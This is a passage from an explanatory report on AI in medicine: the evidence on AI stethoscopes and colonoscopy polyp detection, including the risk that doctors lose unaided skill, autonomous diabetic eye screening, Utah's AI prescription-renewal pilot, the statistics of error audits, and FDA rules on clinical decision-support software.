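The examinations covered at most 1.8% of registered patients. If those patients were five times as likely as average to have heart failure (10% against 2%), they would have accounted for about 9% of diagnoses anyway. If the stethoscope had then multiplied their diagnoses by 2.3, total diagnoses would have risen by about 12%. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the overall increase is 2%. The risk estimate is crude, but even half that risk would imply an increase of about 6%. Much of the 2.3-fold difference therefore probably existed before the examinations.

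The comparison by assignment is strong evidence that handing out stethoscopes and training did not raise detection, but weak evidence about how much the device can help a breathless patient whose doctor uses it properly. Researchers could test that by enrolling patients with symptoms and randomly choosing which of them to examine with the device.

Other AI tools have raised detection in trials that compared groups as assigned, whether or not everyone used the tool. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which AI analysis of electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% of patients to 2.1%. Clinics already record electrocardiograms, so such a tool may be easier to adopt than a new instrument. In another trial, software that searched health records for signs of dementia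 increased diagnoses only when clinics combined it with a patient questionnaire.

If TRICORDER had found more heart failure, it would have shown that doctors could start treatment sooner. Researchers would still have needed to follow the patients to learn whether they stayed out of hospital or lived longer.

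## Colonoscopy: polyp detection by AI and the loss of unaided skill

Most British practices stopped using the AI stethoscope, so it had little chance to change their doctors' habits. With AI for colonoscopy, the worry is that doctors will use it so regularly that they get worse at working without it.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while looking for polyps (growths on the bowel wall). Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancerous, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend an ADR of at least 25%. *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites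 research linking each extra percentage point of ADR to a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer.

Doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas in a single colonoscopy, according to research cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some lie behind folds and never appear on the screen, while others appear but the doctor doesn't recognise them. AI detection software helps only with the ones on the screen. It analyses the live video and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it.

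### More adenomas, but mostly small ones

Randomised trials mostly show that doctors find more adenomas with the software. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients. The three products with the best evidence raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 15–26% in relative terms, so a doctor with an ADR of 30% would reach between 34% and 38%. Fan and colleagues pooled 21 trials and also found that several products increased adenoma detection. But no product significantly increased the detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer.

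Doctors who already search well may gain less from AI. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* describes a German trial of doctors with over ten years' experience. Their adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A much larger US Veterans Health Administration study, in which facilities were randomly assigned to receive the software or not, had more favourable results. It covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with AI, with gains even among doctors who started above 65%, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 facilities without it.

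It is less clear that patients benefit. Many of the extra findings are tiny adenomas, and doctors also remove 11–39% more harmless polyps with AI, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. No randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. In data presented at an American conference and reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the "AI era", compared with 0.21% before it. That comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes between the two periods. The data also seem incomplete, because they show advanced adenomas in fewer than 0.2% of patients, while Orzeszko and colleagues found them in about 5%.

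The link between the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and cancer may be weaker with AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that before AI, a high ADR predicted fewer cancers because it was a sign that the doctor had carefully inspected the whole bowel wall. Software that draws boxes around tiny adenomas can raise the ADR without making the inspection any more careful.

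### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of lost skill. In late 2021, four Polish centres in the randomised ACCEPT trial introduced detection software that switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

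| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas per 100 unaided colonoscopies in both periods, which suggests that any adenomas they newly missed were mostly less serious. Most of the extra adenomas found with AI are also less serious, so it would be inconsistent to count those as a benefit but dismiss the missed ones.

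The main weakness is that the study compared two periods and had no control group of centres without AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the ADR, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

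Chance may also explain part of the fall in ADR. The rate fell at all four centres, but it fell most, by 12 points, at the centre that started highest (39.7%). An unusually high rate over three months is often partly due to chance, and tends to come down whatever the doctors do.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that lost skill may have inflated the results of earlier trials. If doctors who alternate between colonoscopy with and without AI get worse without it, the software will seem to help even if it only restores their old performance. The American study is good evidence against this as a general explanation, because its control facilities had no AI and the facilities with AI still improved on their own earlier detection rate. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI arrived. This could be chance, but it fits the idea that heavier workloads or different patients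 lowered detection both with and without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and less motivated when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, as if they were waiting for the AI's box to appear. Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. A lapse of attention would still harm patients, but it might be quicker to reverse than a real loss of skill.

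### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

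| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding such a polyp. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

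Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using the software. Their measure would also have missed a loss of skill confined to polyps under 5 mm.

A Japanese hospital is a closer comparison to Poland because it put AI in half of its examination rooms and its doctors worked both with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, and that it improved among doctors who started with an ADR of at least 25%. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this reassuring but points out that the study covered one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software. Improvement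 from three years of ordinary practice could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

The letter in *Endoscopy* draws a more worrying conclusion from the same Japanese data. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and more large adenomas, so the AI's green boxes may have drawn their attention to trivial polyps. But the study didn't randomly assign patients, and it is hard to believe that the boxes made doctors overlook half the cancers. A difference between the two groups of patients seems more likely. The American study found no significant difference in cancers detected.

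In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call it hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, presents the study more confidently, as a demonstration of how quickly AI can erode a doctor's abilities. The evidence so far supports the researchers' caution.

### Why the reviewer needs the skill

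The possible loss of unaided skill matters beyond colonoscopy because the case for fallible tools often depends on a person catching their errors. A doctor can notice an adenoma that the software missed only if they could have found it unaided. They also need skill to dismiss a box that the software draws around a harmless fold.

An invented example shows when a loss of skill would do the most harm. Suppose 100 adenomas appear on the screen, the doctor removes every one the AI marks, and the doctor and the AI miss adenomas independently of each other.

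| Adenomas missed per 100 | Doctor would find 75 unaided | Doctor would find 60 unaided |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds 90 | 2.5 | 4 |
| AI finds 60, after drift | 10 | 16 |
| AI switched off | 25 | 40 |

While the AI works well, the decline in the doctor's skill adds only 1.5 missed adenomas per 100, and the hospital would probably not notice it. The same decline adds 6 if the software deteriorates and 15 if it fails completely. In practice, some flat polyps are hard for both doctors and software to spot, so the numbers missed with AI would be higher than these.

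### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Experienced doctors who get worse once had the skill, and the hospital may have a record of their earlier ADR, but a trainee who has always worked with AI has no record of unaided performance. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the American study warned that the software could act as a crutch and hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the software away.

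Both problems have been seen in other professions. Lenharo describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. She also describes a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, and those without one scored 67%.

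Orzeszko and colleagues found the reverse in the one direct comparison in colonoscopy. They studied six Polish doctors who had each done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, three trained with AI and three without. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the doctors trained with AI had an average ADR of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, so they may have learned from the AI's frequent boxes to look more carefully. But three doctors in each group are too few to separate the effect of training from differences in talent, even with 6,000 patients.

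The Norwegian results don't settle the matter either. The less experienced doctors there had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so none of them learned the basics with AI.

### Proposed remedies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend regular practice with the AI off, with patients or in simulation. Nobody has tested whether this preserves skill. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, so if the software caused their decline, working without it part of the time was not enough to prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated, but their unaided detection did not decline.

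At the rates in the American study, doctors who did some colonoscopies without AI to maintain their skills would find an adenoma in about five fewer patients for every 100 of those procedures. Practising on recorded video would avoid this, but it wouldn't let doctors practise steering the camera so that the whole bowel wall comes into view.

Another proposal is to track performance with and without AI separately. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy and recommends monitoring the ADR before, during and after a hospital introduces AI. If performance suffers, the hospital could consider withdrawing the software. Such monitoring is sensible, but it takes a lot of data. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from each period to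 have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each before the software was introduced and 34 afterwards. A hospital could therefore detect a decline across a whole department long before it could identify which doctors had declined.

The European society also wants doctors to have basic competence before they use AI, but its experts made no recommendation on when trainees should start because evidence is so scarce. They found no study of whether training doctors to interact with AI reduces over-reliance. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

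### When a skill can safely lapse

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as eighteenth-century doctors had to. Few patients are worse off for that. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps could spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which polyps matter. They think this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

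Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, answers in the same article that AI, unlike older tools, needs long-term human supervision because its performance can drift. Checking that the AI still works takes doctors who can work without it, which isn't true of a stethoscope.

If the software stops working, the fallback is fairly easy because most colonoscopy patients can wait for another appointment. Undetected drift in the software's performance is a harder problem, but not every doctor needs to be able to catch it. A hospital could have a few doctors regularly practice unaided and check a sample of recorded colonoscopies for polyps the software missed. These doctors could not find polyps that the camera never showed, so every doctor would still need to be good at exposing the bowel wall.

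The Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy the software for all its facilities, which together perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. Once every facility has it, there will be no control group like the one in the American study. Hospitals that want to know whether their doctors' unaided skill is changing will have to start measuring it before the software arrives.

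## Systems that act without a clinician checking each case

Doctors who check an AI tool's outputs have to maintain a skill that the tool may weaken. A few tools avoid this problem because no doctor checks their individual outputs. The software reads an eye photograph or renews a prescription, and the patient's care goes ahead on that basis. The safety of this arrangement depends on what else would stop an error.

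### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. Regular screening prevents most of the resulting blindness, and medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination. Many patients don't get one, partly because eye specialists are scarce.

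In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, as the first AI system in any specialty to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. A trained staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough, so the operator can retake poor ones, and a second looks for retinopathy. If the second detects more than a mild case, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient returns for another test in a year. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the result is available during the visit, without a specialist or remote reading centre.

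The specialist still examines the patients the software refers and can send healthy ones home, but nobody checks the patients it clears, so its most serious errors are the cases it misses.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, by Abràmoff and colleagues, reports the trial behind the FDA's decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at primary care clinics. Specialist photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of each retina, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded to establish who had the disease. The researchers had set the pass marks in advance.

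| | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The specificity was comfortably above its pass mark, but the sensitivity only just passed, and given the interval, the true sensitivity could be a few points below 85%.

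In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, 1,000 patients with usable images would include 238 with the disease. The software would refer 208 of those 238 and clear the other 30. It would also refer 71 patients who didn't have the disease.

Missing one case in eight is less alarming here than it would be in an emergency department, because retinopathy usually worsens slowly and a patient whom the software wrongly clears should have another test in a year. That second test may add less protection than expected, since the software may misread the same eye again. Many patients would otherwise have had no examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

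Screening saves sight only if the patients who need treatment then get it. If half of all patients with retinopathy would see a specialist for a yearly examination anyway, the specialist could find at most 50 of every 100 cases. Testing all 100 patients with the AI system would find 87, but those patients would still have to make and keep an appointment. If fewer than about 57% of them did, fewer than 50 would reach a specialist and the clinic would have gained nothing. A clinic that uses the system should therefore count the appointments its patients attend as well as the tests they complete.

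The same article summarises a large evaluation of a rival system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive visits to the English screening programme. EyeArt's sensitivity for retinopathy that needed referral was 95.7%. This is good evidence of accuracy in ordinary patients, because using consecutive visits meant nobody could pick out the easy cases. It doesn't show that EyeArt is better than LumineticsCore, since the two studies used different patients and different standards for deciding who had the disease.

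Makers have generally kept testing new versions and rival products in prospective studies. LumineticsCore's maker developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes only one photograph per eye and captures less of the retina. The company sensibly funded a separate study of this version at eight primary care practices, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) compared another system, AEYE-DS, with expert readers in three studies of more than 1,200 patients.

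Removing the clinician also has a drawback that accuracy figures don't measure. If a specialist reads every photograph, the clinic learns each time the specialist and the software disagree. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous systems lose this continual feedback. A clinic could still hear about false alarms from the specialists who see referred patients, but it would learn about missed cases only by having someone re-read photographs the software had cleared.

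### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for a limited trial. The system covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

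*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, sets out the terms. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software compares the details with Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works, and checks for side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

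The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. It must pass a request to a physician if the case is complicated or the information conflicts, for example when Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

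The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review a sample of 5–10% each month.

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 renewals of its own and the office's approval before it moves to the second phase. Counting each group separately is an improvement, because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets would reveal very little about the risks of renewing a blood thinner.

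### The first five months

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives percentages from the first five months, and the figures below are calculated from them.

| Per 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
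| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 280 |
| Physician agreed | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had hesitated over, and counting the ones the second approved raises the figure to 97%. This method could only raise the figure. A second review of the other 655 renewals would probably have produced some objections too.

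The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask an important question. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that state officials prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is fair evidence that the software decides much as a physician would from the same information, but weaker evidence that it is safe, because two reviewers with the same incomplete history can make the same mistake. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, similarly argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the software is safe to use independently. The state has started an independent evaluation.

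Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 overcautious decisions but probably increase the 22 that neither physician would approve. The earlier results would then come from a previous version of the system.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. A physician was approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents reflects the safety of the software and physician together.

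### What a renewal depends on

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This is a good defence of the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether the state can do without that review.

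In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a more substantial answer in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office accepted that Surescripts shows little more than which drugs a patient has received. A full medical record might also show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. But human prescribers often work without this information too. Covering doctors clear queues of refill requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring full records would exclude many of the people the service could help most.

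This is the right comparison, since the alternative to the software is often a hurried refill or no refill. But the office also conceded that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles. An emergency doctor without the records can at least examine the patient. The office decided to encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, but not to require either.

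It justified this partly by claiming that the permitted list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, which isn't quite right. The list in the signed agreement includes metformin, a diabetes drug that can build up if the kidneys fail, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The memorandum itself proposed requiring recent blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and for three drugs that prevent clots.

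Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several of these drugs. The office responded by adding screening questions, requiring physician visits and removing flecainide from the list, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that can also cause dangerous ones. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, later came off the list too. Clinicians may do more good by objecting to an unsafe rule than by checking individual cases, because removing flecainide protects every patient who would have asked for it.

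### How much a clean audit proves

If the pilot reaches its third phase, the state will rely largely on samples to detect errors. Even if an audit finds no errors, the state can use it to estimate an upper limit on the error rate.

Suppose that a share *p* of all cases contains a serious error. The chance that 300 randomly chosen cases include none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

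(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If *n* random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Random cases audited, with no serious error | 95% upper bound | Equivalent in 100,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 errors |
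| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 errors |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 errors |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 errors |

An audit that finds no serious errors in 300 cases is therefore compatible with up to about 1,000 such errors a year in a service that handles 100,000 cases a year. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the audit can't show that.

Utah's plan looks better by this measure. At 100,000 renewals a year, a 5–10% sample would cover 5,000 to 10,000 cases. But at a new service with 2,000 renewals a year, it would cover only 100 to 200, too few to bring the bound below 1.5%. It would be better to choose the largest error rate that patients should have to accept and calculate the sample size from that, rather than use a fixed percentage.

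The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every serious error they see. If they recognise only half, 300 cases provide as much information as 150, and the bound doubles to 2%. Physicians who see only what the AI asked the patient may well miss some errors. They would find more if they also phoned a few patients or looked up their full medical records.

An overall sample can also hide a problem with one drug. If 300 cases were spread evenly over 190 drugs, there would be fewer than two per drug. Auditors could sample more renewals of the drugs that do the most harm when something goes wrong. They also need to restart the count after a significant change to the software.

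### What takes the reviewer's place

The case for doing without a reviewer is stronger for eye screening than for prescription renewals, mainly because the task is narrower. LumineticsCore checks one kind of photograph for one disease, and the photograph contains most of the relevant information. Doctronic's software handles many drugs and depends on what patients know about themselves, so it can miss a problem such as a decline in kidney function that hasn't caused symptoms.

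A narrow task also makes it easier for software to refuse unsuitable cases, such as a blurred photograph. Doctronic's escalation rules are sensible, but they work only on problems that show up in the information the software receives. If a cardiologist stopped a drug last week and neither the patient nor the database mentions it, the software can't detect the change.

LumineticsCore also had to pass a fixed test before anyone relied on it. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates the state will track, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the company must reach. Doctronic's executives would not tell the AP whether they had sought permission from the FDA (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

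Utah set clearer conditions for a newer pilot. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne, including first prescriptions. The software scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses from eight creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the company may reduce physicians' review only if the physicians agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions. The software also must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and should have been sent to a physician. Under the same 95% rule, Doctronic's software would have failed on the first physician's opinion (91%) and passed on the more generous count (97%), so a pass mark needs a rule for counting agreement.

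The rule about hard stops may prove little, even though it sounds strict. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. If only 10 of those patients should trigger a hard stop, software that catches all 10 could still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. Nolla could test the software better with several hundred invented patients who ought to trigger one. The low stakes of acne treatment also help, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, nevertheless objects to AI practising medicine on its own. He argues that such systems should meet standards as high as those for human doctors and doubts that they can.

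All of these systems still need clinicians to handle the exceptions. At Doctronic's early rate, 28,000 of every 100,000 requests would go to a physician. If there are too few physicians, patients whose requests the software refuses may run out of medicine while they wait, and the company will be under pressure to refuse fewer requests.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the errors. The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. It is a good one because the maker, unlike the clinic, can correct the software. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. But Utah's officials found that its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. They proposed deleting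 the first provision and exempting renewals from the cap. The state now requires companies in its pilots to carry insurance or self-insure, and forbids them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

Other tools in hospitals and clinics could not work this way. If Epic's first sepsis model had ordered antibiotics by itself at the Michigan hospital, about seven of every eight patients it treated would not have had sepsis. Discharge summaries have no single correct version to set a pass mark against, and they vary too much for anyone to list in advance the cases that software should refuse. Checking a sample of cases would also protect patients poorly where a rare error can kill within hours, because auditors would usually find the error only after the patient had died.

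## Laws that rely on clinician review, and who answers for errors

Most clinical AI tools still need a clinician to check their outputs, and lawmakers have built that check into their rules. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because a clinician can review it. In the European Union, makers and hospitals must make review possible. If the review fails, a court may have to decide who is liable.

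Suppose a 62-year-old man sees his doctor about back pain that has lasted three months. Software reads his record and recommends physiotherapy, giving too little weight to recent blood tests that show mild anaemia and slightly raised calcium. Together with the pain, those results should make a doctor think of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The doctor has 15 minutes for the visit, finds the recommendation reasonable and accepts it. Eight months later, one of the man's vertebrae collapses and a hospital diagnoses myeloma.

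### Software that American law does not treat as a device

In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on that change, lists four criteria. The maker must intend the software:

1. not to analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing
2. to display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines
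3. to support a health professional's decisions or make recommendations to them
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it

Software that meets all four criteria doesn't need FDA clearance. Its maker doesn't have to show the agency any evidence that it works, and the law relies on the professional's judgment instead.

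The FDA published an earlier interpretation of the criteria in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The agency replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, then re-issued the replacement on 29 January with a small correction.

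| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | A device | Still fails the criteria, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | A device | The same leniency, for some scores |
| Automation bias | Discussed under recommendations | Discussed under independent review |
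| Explanation of the software's reasoning | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant facts first |

The first change is easy to mistake for an exemption. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific directive does more than support a decision. It has simply chosen not to act against some of it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a lawyers' comparison of the two versions, point out that developers get the same result either way, but that the agency can withdraw its leniency later. (They also remark that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The re-issued text does, once, in a list of methods that a maker might describe.)

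One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the back-pain software. It assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, either conservative treatment or referral to a spine specialist, and a health professional reviews the recommendation.

The condition that only one option is appropriate works badly when the software is wrong. The software presented physiotherapy alone as the only appropriate option, but the man needed more tests. The FDA presumably judges what the software is meant to do rather than each output. Even so, a list with "investigate the blood results" in second place would have given the doctor a reason to open them. The argument for the FDA's change is that implausible alternatives waste doctors' time, and that doctors stop reading lists that include them.

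### Urgent decisions and independent review

The FDA accepts that automation bias gets worse when people have no time to weigh other information. So when it judges whether a professional can independently review a software recommendation, it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is.

Moving these points from one criterion to another matters in combination with the new leniency, although Gonzalez and Newberger think it changes nothing in practice. The FDA overlooks a single recommendation only if the software passes the test of independent review, and software for urgent decisions fails that test. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device, as does software that directs the care of someone with acute back pain after an injury.

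The boundary between software that counts as a medical device and software that doesn't is blurred. The FDA's examples of devices include software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. But at a public briefing in March, an FDA official said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours would make software a device (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

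For software to pass the test, the FDA recommends that its makers identify the intended patients and users, name the data it needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The software should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient and which data are missing. A language model can pass if it provides enough of this information.

These recommendations can affect whether the FDA considers software a device. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests a list of follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but the FDA still considers the software a device because the maker doesn't disclose which parts of the patient's record it uses, how the test data differed from the training data, or what drove each recommendation.

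But all of this concerns the product and its labelling. A maker doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the recommendations, or that they catch mistakes when they do. The FDA says makers may sometimes need to test the software with users. Its official at the March briefing had no specific recommendations when asked what evidence would be suitable.

The rule also covers time pressure only when it comes from an emergency. Three months of back pain is not an emergency, so the FDA would expect the doctor to have time to review the recommendation. However, the doctor had only 15 minutes to take a history, examine the patient, write a note and explain the plan. A crowded schedule can prevent a proper review just as an emergency can, but it doesn't make the software a device.

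### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests a different approach but sets no rules.

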